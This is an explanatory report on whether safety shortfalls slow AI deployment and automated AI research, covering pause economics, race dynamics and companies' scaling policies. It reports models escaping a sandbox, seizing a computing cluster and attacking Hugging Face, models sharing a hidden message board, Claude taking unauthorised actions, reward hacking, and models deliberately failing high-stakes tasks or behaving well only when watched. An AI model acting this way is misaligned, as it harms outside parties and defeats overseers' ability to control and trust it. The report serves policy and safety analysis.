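# Whether safety shortfalls limit the deployment of AI and the automation of AI research

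## What a safety shortfall is and how it could hold AI research back

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic, a US company, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase in May 2026. These models have known defects. They sometimes act against instructions, people can use them to do harm, and some have broken out of their test environments.

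A safety shortfall is the gap between how safe an AI system needs to be for a given use and how safe its developer can show it to be. The same model may be safe enough to draft code that an engineer will read but far from safe enough to run experiments overnight unsupervised. Even a model that would behave perfectly has a shortfall if its developer cannot make a safety case, a structured, reviewable argument that the use is acceptably safe.

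Safety shortfalls might limit how widely people deploy AI, how much AI research companies automate, or how quickly AI gains new abilities. They can limit one of these without limiting the others. For example, a company can keep a model from the public for safety reasons and still use it to build a better one.

### From pretraining to general release

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developer can hold it back at five stages. The first is pretraining, the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and earns a reward for success. RL is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training. Gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes that year's International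 AI Safety Report. A company that halts only pretraining therefore still has a productive way to improve its existing models.

The next stage is internal deployment, when a company uses a model for its own work, including research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says this usually lasts weeks or months before any public release. For example, Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. The developer may then release the model to selected users (restricted release) or to any customer (general release). Some companies use more detailed categories. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for instance, distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed release and open release.

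Companies' safety policies distinguish between using a model and making one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt deployment separately from commitments to halt development. Internal deployment matters most for AI research because that is where a finished model starts to work on its successors. A ban on general release does not stop a company from using a model internally.

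### Where AI does research work

Forecasters usually split AI research into two abilities, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Software engineering is writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste is deciding which experiments are worth trying.

AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that more code does not increase research in proportion, because coding is only part of the job. AI also runs experiments well when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to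 reach fourfold. The company warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is.

AI's ability to choose what research to do is harder to assess. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 combined hours. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

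Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 control moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the 64% figure doesn't show that the model has better judgment than a human. People still mostly decide which problems matter and which results to believe.

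If that too passed to AI, the result would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, which improve theirs in turn, with people doing less and less of the work. This can happen to different degrees. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the range. At one end are chores such as writing code to filter data, which AI models have done for years. At the other, a model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding, which Amodei says AI cannot yet do.

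### Misalignment, misuse and security

Misalignment means that a model pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. One source is reward hacking, in which a model trained with reinforcement learning learns to earn its reward in a way the trainers did not intend, such as cheating on a test. IFP recounts that in July 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, among them the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in afterwards, attributed this to the models pursuing a score and did not find a longer-term scheme.

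Misuse safeguards are the filters, refusals and account checks meant to stop people from using a model for harm. A perfectly obedient model can still fall short on misuse, because it will also obey criminals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also separates misuse from loss of control: whether someone can build a weapon with a model depends on its safeguards and how the developer tests them, while whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, inspects it and holds it back when something looks wrong.

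Security can be weak in two places, the protection of model weights and the test environments, or sandboxes. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Sandboxes are closed-off computer systems in which models try out tasks. The OpenAI break-out involved both a weak sandbox and misaligned models, and fixing either would have prevented it. How long a halt has to last depends on which problem needs fixing. Engineers may be able to repair a sandbox in weeks, but nobody knows how long it takes to make a model reliably well-behaved.

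These shortfalls also matter at different stages. Misuse safeguards matter mostly at release, because they aren't designed to stop a company's own researchers, although Maheshwari and colleagues do ask companies to report on insider threats. A model that is kept off the market because it lacks these safeguards may still be doing research inside the company. Misalignment and poor security also matter earlier, during training and internal deployment.

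### How a shortfall turns into a limit

The least visible route is distrust. If people cannot rely on what an AI system produces, they must check it, or keep the task for themselves. The cost of checking grows as everything else speeds up, a pattern that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Let *c* be the share of a project's time that goes on human checking, and suppose that AI makes all the rest *s* times faster. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

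1 / (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*s*).

If checking takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI gets, the project can't go more than five times faster unless checking also takes less time.

Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But engineers reviewed each other's code long before AI wrote any of it, and they mostly look for ordinary bugs. A review queue is evidence of a safety shortfall only if part of the checking exists because the AI that wrote the code might be misaligned. Companies can also have AI do the checking. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated Claude reviewer would have spotted about one in three of them. Automated review eases the bottleneck for ordinary bugs, but it helps less with misalignment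 because the reviewer may be misaligned in the same way as the AI that wrote the code.

A developer can also decide to stop, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did with some training for a few weeks in 2026. Competition discourages this. Anthropic argues that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who is ahead. A milder option is to move staff and computing power to other work. IFP proposes this for research that crosses a risk threshold, with the resources going to safety work or to wider use of existing models. Staff and computers could then all stay in use, so an outsider would have trouble telling that any research had stopped.

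Finally, a government or a customer can refuse to accept an AI system. The laws that now apply inside AI companies mostly require paperwork. California's Senate Bill 53, in the wording quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, requires large developers to assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use" of their frontier models. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also call for risk plans and reports, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases. A hospital that refuses to use an AI system with its patients reduces deployment, and perhaps the developer's income, but it cannot stop the developer's researchers from carrying on as before.

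### Calendar delay and capability delay

Calendar delay is how long an activity stops. Capability delay is how much later a given level of AI ability arrives as a result, and it can be very different from the calendar delay.

Suppose a company starts a pretraining run six weeks late while all its other research continues. The model from that run may well arrive six weeks late. Meanwhile, researchers keep looking for better training methods, with the extra computing power that the postponement left free, and the run can use whatever they find. If the next model's run keeps its original date, the delay affects that model mainly because researchers spent six weeks working with the old model's help instead of the delayed model's. If the delayed model would have made them 10% faster (an invented figure), they lost 10% of six weeks' work, or about four days.

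The answer depends heavily on that figure. Had the new model doubled the researchers' speed, they would have lost six weeks of work at the old pace, or three weeks at the new one. The answer also depends on whether later training runs can stay on schedule. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a six-week pretraining delay, with research continuing, would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. A waiting period, by contrast, bars a new model for a set time from helping to make later models more capable. It directly restricts internal deployment, so a short waiting period for every new model can hold back capabilities more than a long halt to a single run.

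Some of the delay may also disappear after a halt ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting the computing power used for training leads to rapid progress later if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely catch up to where they would have been. The capability delay measured on the day a halt ends may therefore overstate the lasting delay.

### What would count as evidence

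A safety shortfall has held back progress in AI capabilities if all of the following are true:

1. Some work stopped.
2. It stopped for safety reasons.
3. It would otherwise have gone ahead.
4. Some level of capability arrived later as a result.

A company's announcement covers the first two, though only on the company's word. Doubts usually start with the third. After Amodei announced in November 2026 that Anthropic had put off its next pretraining run until January, a reader going by Archimedes raised one in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Perhaps the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside would expose a sham. Neither had evidence. A start date recorded before the safety decision would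 help, as would logs of what the computers did in the meantime.

A shortage of computing power is the main rival explanation for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that larger computing projects take longer to complete, which slows the growth of computing power regardless of safety concerns. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures capability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. On the paper's assumptions, which rule out runaway progress from software alone, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A company waiting for chips could postpone a training run for months and say it was doing so out of caution.

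Research can speed up even while safety shortfalls hold it back. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which summarised METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Without its safety shortfalls, the company might have gone faster still. Testing this requires an estimate of how fast it would have gone without them, and outsiders see little of the data for making one. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

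## Arguments about whether safety problems slow AI development on their own

Some people think safety shortfalls limit AI development even if no company chooses to slow down and no government forces it to. They argue that an AI system nobody can trust is worth less to its developer, who must then repair it or use it less. They also expect a developer that deploys a faulty system anyway to face lawsuits, lose customers and bring regulation on itself.

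### When it pays to hand over a task

A simple sum helps to test the argument from usefulness. Suppose a researcher would need *T* hours to do a task. If an AI system does the task instead, the researcher spends *R* hours checking the result. There is still a chance *p* that a failure slips through, and such a failure later costs *C* hours. On average, handing over the task saves

*T* − (*R* + *p* × *C*)

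hours. Take an eight-hour task with one hour of checking and a 3% chance of an unnoticed failure (all the figures here are invented). If a failure costs 40 hours, handing over the task saves 5.8 hours. If a failure costs 400 hours, handing it over loses 5 hours. The break-even point is a failure cost of about 233 hours.

Most routine research probably falls well below that point. A bug in the code for a small experiment may lead to a rerun and a few days of confusion. If each unnoticed failure does the equivalent of 40 hours of damage, handing the work to the AI is worthwhile as long as it fails unnoticed less than 17.5% of the time. High-stakes research leaves much less room for error, because a mistake in the training data for a frontier model, or in the software that monitors other AI systems, could waste weeks of an expensive run or leave a misaligned model in use. The rate of unnoticed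 failures has to be below 1.75% if each one does 400 hours of damage, and below 0.175% if each does 4,000.

The argument therefore supports a partial limit on automation. Companies would automate ordinary coding and experiments early, but have people make the decisions that could ruin a lot of other work. Those decisions would limit the speed of the whole project, as human checking does under Amdahl's law.

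But a developer can do other things with an unreliable model besides using it less:

| Case | *T* | *R* | *p* | *C* | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes task | 8 | 1 | 3% | 400 | −5 |
| Same task, more checking | 8 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 | 3 |
| Longer task | 80 | 10 | 3% | 400 | 58 |
| Longer task, costlier failure | 80 | 10 | 3% | 4,000 | −50 |

If two more hours of checking catch most of the failures, the loss becomes a small saving. A more capable model can also take on longer tasks, so each task handed to it replaces more human work. Unless failures become more damaging at the same rate, the developer gains by using the model even though it is no more reliable than before. The main weakness of the argument from usefulness seems to be that a model that is good enough at research can be worth using despite its known flaws.

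Repairing a model does not have to slow research either, because a company could take the computing power for repairs from its customers and give them worse service. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the extra power for safety comes out of the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Shifting power from customers to safety lowers that to 51%, and the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most about one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

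### Hidden failures and other people's losses

The formula's *p* is hard to estimate because a company's records show the failures that its checkers caught, and *p* is the rate of those they missed. Suppose a company believes that the rate on the high-stakes task is 0.5% when it is really 3%. The company expects to save five hours each time it hands over the task, but loses five. It has no reason to stop until it discovers one of the failures. Researchers have measured failure rates for some kinds of work, but the rate for one kind may not predict the rate for another well.

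A safety problem can't deter developers who haven't noticed it. Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 newsletter post, that OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI discovered this only after its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the problem did not slow training during those months.

Attempts to fix a safety problem can make it worse. When developers see a model misbehave, they can train it to stop, but the model may learn to behave well only where they look. The visible failure rate falls whether or not the fault is fixed, and developers will then use the model more and check it less. If the fault remains, the pressure to make AI useful has removed the evidence that would have limited its use. This argument shows only that training could have this effect, and experiments are needed to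 find out how often it does.

The formula also treats failures as accidents. A misaligned model that understood its situation might fail on purpose on the tasks where failure does the most damage, making *p* highest where *C* is highest. A low failure rate on routine work would then be weak evidence that the model is safe to use on high-stakes tasks.

Even a developer that knows *p* exactly may make a decision that is bad for society, because it counts only its own losses. Suppose a failure on the eight-hour task loses the developer 40 hours and outsiders 360. With a 3% failure rate, the developer gains 5.8 hours on average by handing over the task, but outsiders lose 10.8, for a net loss of 5 hours. Hugging Face was one such outsider when OpenAI's models attacked it.

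### Lawsuits, customers and regulators

Lawsuits can in principle correct this. If courts made the developer pay for the other 360 hours, it would have a reason not to hand over the task. Amodei wants to keep the existing rule that companies are responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. But he rejects the claim that liability is enough to ensure safety, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Mowshowitz agrees because, he writes, the incentives "do not line up".

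Safety problems might not slow AI development on their own, because courts mostly act after the harm and a company can't pay out more than it owns. A disaster that kills millions therefore costs the company no more than one that merely bankrupts it. A near miss may also leave nobody with much to sue over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) notes that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. The damages a court would award after such an incident are a poor measure of the danger it revealed.

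Amodei has more faith in reputation. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on the rest. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he reports, the other companies almost always take much more interest in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. He gives no figures, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Companies gain reputation only for what outsiders can see, so reputation does little about hidden faults. Amodei now asks for legislation, which suggests he doesn't think reputation is enough either.

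Regulation has so far been slow to follow incidents. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, demanding a pause and threatening Senate action if they refused. He reminded them of their promises, including Anthropic's 2023 pledge, since dropped, to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that US legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats took control of Congress in January.

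In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects politicians to act eventually. If nobody has given them a workable plan by then, he thinks they may shut down a lab or two, or ban the deployment of new models. The threat of regulation is therefore real but hard for a company to plan around. It gives the company a strong reason to avoid public incidents, and a weaker reason to look for faults that others haven't noticed.

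### The race

A company that stops to fix its models may fall behind its rivals. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, says the leading US companies feel trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both held back. If Hammond is right, every company could be alarmed by its own safety shortfalls and still not slow down.

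In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, doubts that the incentives have to be this bad. He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. The game is then closer to a stag hunt, in which each player does best to match what the other does.

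Whether this is a stag hunt depends on how much the players value winning, which Carlsmith leaves open. Suppose that two countries each value a world they lead at 100, a world their rival leads at 40 and extinction at 0, and that each is equally likely to win if both rush. If its rival rushes, a country can expect 33 from rushing and 16 from holding back. If its rival holds back, it can expect 50 from rushing. If both countries value a world in which neither dominates at 70, holding back together is worth 63 to each, so each does better to hold back as long as the other does. If they value that world at only 50, holding back together is worth 45, so each does better to rush whatever the other does. Both then end up with 33 when they could have had 45, which is Hammond's prisoner's dilemma.

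The disagreement is therefore about how much worse a shared outcome is than victory, and how much safer a joint slowdown would make everyone. Carlsmith also points out that a player who thinks the danger is imaginary will rush anyway and won't want an agreement. One such company with a realistic chance of winning may be enough to restart the race.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further than Carlsmith after the events of the summer. He argued that the situation had become so dangerous that it was irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that each company that stopped would make it easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz didn't think things had reached that point, but he was much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier. Of the arguments here, Irving's comes closest to describing a limit that would arise on its own and hold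 despite competition. But it works only if the companies agree about the danger, and most of them continued the research.

The race with China raises the same problem between countries. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have weaker American models to train their own on (distillation) and less advanced algorithms to steal. A slowdown would therefore hurt the United States less than it first appears, though this benefit would shrink as Chinese companies relied less on American work.

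### Carlsmith on capability restraint

Carlsmith argues that the safe development of advanced AI depends on three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast the risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. The argument from usefulness assumes that developers can evaluate the risks well enough and will show restraint because it is in their interest. Carlsmith, by contrast, thinks people have to build the means of restraint before they need it.

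A single company can restrain itself in two ways. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can use the lead to work on safety, but only until they catch up. Or it can drop out of the race and accept falling behind. That removes one source of danger, and the company can still publish safety research, but the remaining companies are as dangerous as before.

Carlsmith is therefore more interested in restraint that covers many companies at once, and he is fairly hopeful about achieving this within one country. Companies would keep competing and keep their trade secrets. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would submit a safety case to a public body that builds no AI, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making any. The body would need the power to approve steps as well as block them. Carlsmith thinks a scheme that could only block steps would be harder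 to get adopted, and would waste some of the time it gained if it also blocked safety research.

Approving AI systems as safe is harder between rival countries. An inspector who judges an American company's safety case may need to see the company's most valuable algorithms, and the United States would assume that a Chinese inspector would pass them on. Better algorithms also limit how long a pause can last. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress would probably be slower during a pause, although AI that does research could speed it up.

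He concludes that an international pause of a few years may be feasible, but one lasting decades would be far harder to keep up. *The Closing Window* (2026) supports the worry about waiting too long, finding that the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models could each make it difficult or impossible for governments to restrain AI later.

Restraint also has drawbacks. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Suppose safe superintelligence would eliminate both. On his simple model, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years. He worries more about restraint that concentrates power in a single project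 or government, or that gives authoritarian countries an advantage. So although he favours restraint, he opposes keeping it in place until someone can prove that AI is safe.

### Should the pace depend on safety cases?

Carlsmith's domestic scheme resembles what Alek Westover calls safety-case-based pacing. Before deploying a model, a company must submit a safety case to outside auditors. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) defends an earlier version of this idea, responsible scaling policies (RSPs), under which companies set limits that apply once a model has dangerous capabilities. The post argues that these limits are clearly justified because they target definite harms. It adds that governments are good at imposing safety standards on the remaining companies once most have accepted them.

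Amodei wants the law to work in a similar way. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he is open to limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, but he prefers blocking the training and deployment of models that lack matching safeguards, because this gives companies an incentive to build safer technology. A cap on computing power would slow companies regardless of how careful they were, whereas a company blocked under Amodei's rule could proceed once it made its model safer. In effect, the law would create the limit that usefulness and competition fail to provide, since it would delay developers of unsafe models even if those models were useful.

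OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, take a similar position. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes them as saying that companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, argues that blocking only dangerous deployments would be a poor way to set the pace of AI development, even if companies always knew whether deploying a given model would cause direct harm. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms before it had deployed or even built anything dangerous. Companies might also wait too long to stop and find that they can't slow down as quickly as they expected. Rivals would find a promise to stop later hard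 to believe, he argues, whereas slowing down now would show that a company is serious. And if a model's bad behaviour in a test can halt development, companies have a reason to run fewer such tests.

Westover's most serious objection to safety audits is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model with dangerous capabilities is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects them to approve dangerous models, which would then be officially certified as safe. He also worries that auditors might favour some companies over others, or delay development for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

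Amodei's proposal partly answers these objections. It would require risk assessments, including of security, when a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release. The objection about theft is therefore weaker against his proposal than against a rule that covers only deployment. A government could also address the concern that restrictions would take effect too late by setting the thresholds low. But neither measure would help auditors who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

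TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could fall well short of its developer's own safety standards without reaching that threshold, so a threshold this high would do little to create the incentive that Amodei described a month later.

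Westover would prefer limits that don't require anyone to judge a particular model. He suggests a six-month waiting period for new models, or a cap on computing power for AI research at zero or 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a version of the cap in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then shift computing power from capability research to customers and safety work. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 64% of total computing power to 19%.

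Leicht thinks caps would be fairly easy to game. A company could, for example, relabel capability research as safety research, and auditors would again have to use their judgement. Caps also give a company no reward for making its models safer. In August, Mowshowitz looked at several ways of slowing AI and was most interested in requiring safety cases, although he recognised that this would be harder to implement. Lifland shares Westover's doubts but still thinks the government should be able to block dangerous models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits.

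Westover and Leicht disagree less than Westover's title suggests. Westover's plan includes developing a science of risk assessment, which safety cases need in order to work, and Leicht argues for using limits on computing power, safety tests and speed limits in sequence. They disagree mainly about what to do before that science exists. Westover's argument here is stronger, because a rule that rewards safety can work only if someone can measure safety. Until then, a cap is easier to audit, even if companies partly evade it.

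## What companies have promised to stop, and when

Some AI companies have voluntary written policies on when they will withhold a model, and each company can rewrite its own. The policies are still useful evidence because they record what a company thought it should halt before it knew what it would lose by halting. Anthropic and OpenAI each halted some work in 2026, so their promises can now be compared with what they did.

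### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of capability and the safeguards each level would need. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did.

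Anthropic kept the promise through several revisions. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, because such models might lead to progress too fast for the company to evaluate. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because it said the shorter interval led to rushed work. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) reports some minor lapses under the first version, including finishing one round of tests three days late and running some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

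On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. On 24 February it replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* (2026). The company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. In its new policy, Anthropic argues more fully that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful will lose their ability to do safety research.

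The timing is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the promise because it was about to take effect. A comprehensive rewrite presumably takes longer than two weeks, and if the research threshold had been crossed, the company would first have had to write a case about misalignment risks. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks that specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Either way, the old promise is poor evidence that safety shortfalls limit development, because Anthropic withdrew it before keeping it would have meant pausing while other developers pressed on. According to Anthropic's new policy, that situation, which the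 company had feared, had "not yet arisen".

### When Anthropic must delay now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Its remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a new threshold for automated AI research. They also depend on its competitors:

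| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
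| Strong evidence that one has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| At least one is close behind or ahead and cannot show that its model is safe | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not spell out the last case, but it follows from the others. It may be the most likely, since one careless or secretive competitor is enough to cause it. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

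The company may still pause whenever it thinks it should, as it made explicit in April 2026. Its policy now states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

### The acceleration threshold

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The threshold is also met if AI progress has dramatically accelerated. Anthropic's test for this has two parts:

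1. The company observes or expects AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. A sustained pace is one that lasted at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that the doubling comes largely from automating research, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, and progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

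If a company normally triples both the computing power it uses for training and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling that pace would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Doubling every researcher's productivity might fall well short of this, because doubling one input to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

Anthropic has clarified the test twice since February, both times choosing the reading that is harder to meet. In April it specified that the doubling refers to AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases where progress is steady or slowing overall, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue. That is reasonable, but it means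 a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes the filing and argues that the company has probably already met the test. The argument relies on METR's findings that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in a year and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has lasted. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic or see the unredacted version.

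Cotra's case is strong on the second part of the test, which requires only a plausible explanation, but less certain on the first. METR compared one year with the year before, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI. If an earlier period was faster, Anthropic may not have doubled that pace. If AI was already speeding up research in the comparison year, the true baseline is slower and the case for a doubling is stronger. The test also covers a doubling that the company only expects, so there is little difference between "may imminently meet" and "has met".

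Meeting the test would not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company's plans for that stage are:

- ambitious research projects on security
- logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems would search for threats and suspicious behaviour
- systematic tests of its models' alignment
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than outside bug hunters do
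- risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Anthropic would have to delay only in the first two cases in the table. The first case has two requirements. One also covers a highly capable model that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, so the filing suggests that the company is close to meeting it. The other is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

None of Anthropic's halts in 2026 appears to have followed from these promises. In the summer it paused some reinforcement learning and some cybersecurity tests after its models took unauthorised actions. It told Axios that it wanted time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules. It had not yet declared any model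 highly capable, so it was acting on its own judgement. It was probably also doing so when it postponed the pretraining run in November, although by then it was closer to the threshold.

### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level must also have these safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

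This promise is stronger than any in Anthropic's current policy, because the instruction to halt doesn't mention competitors. But OpenAI sets the standard itself and can end the halt once it has done so. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits OpenAI with addressing misalignment during internal deployment. It still concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

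OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledge the change, and it must stay more protective than the other developer. Before this version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk.

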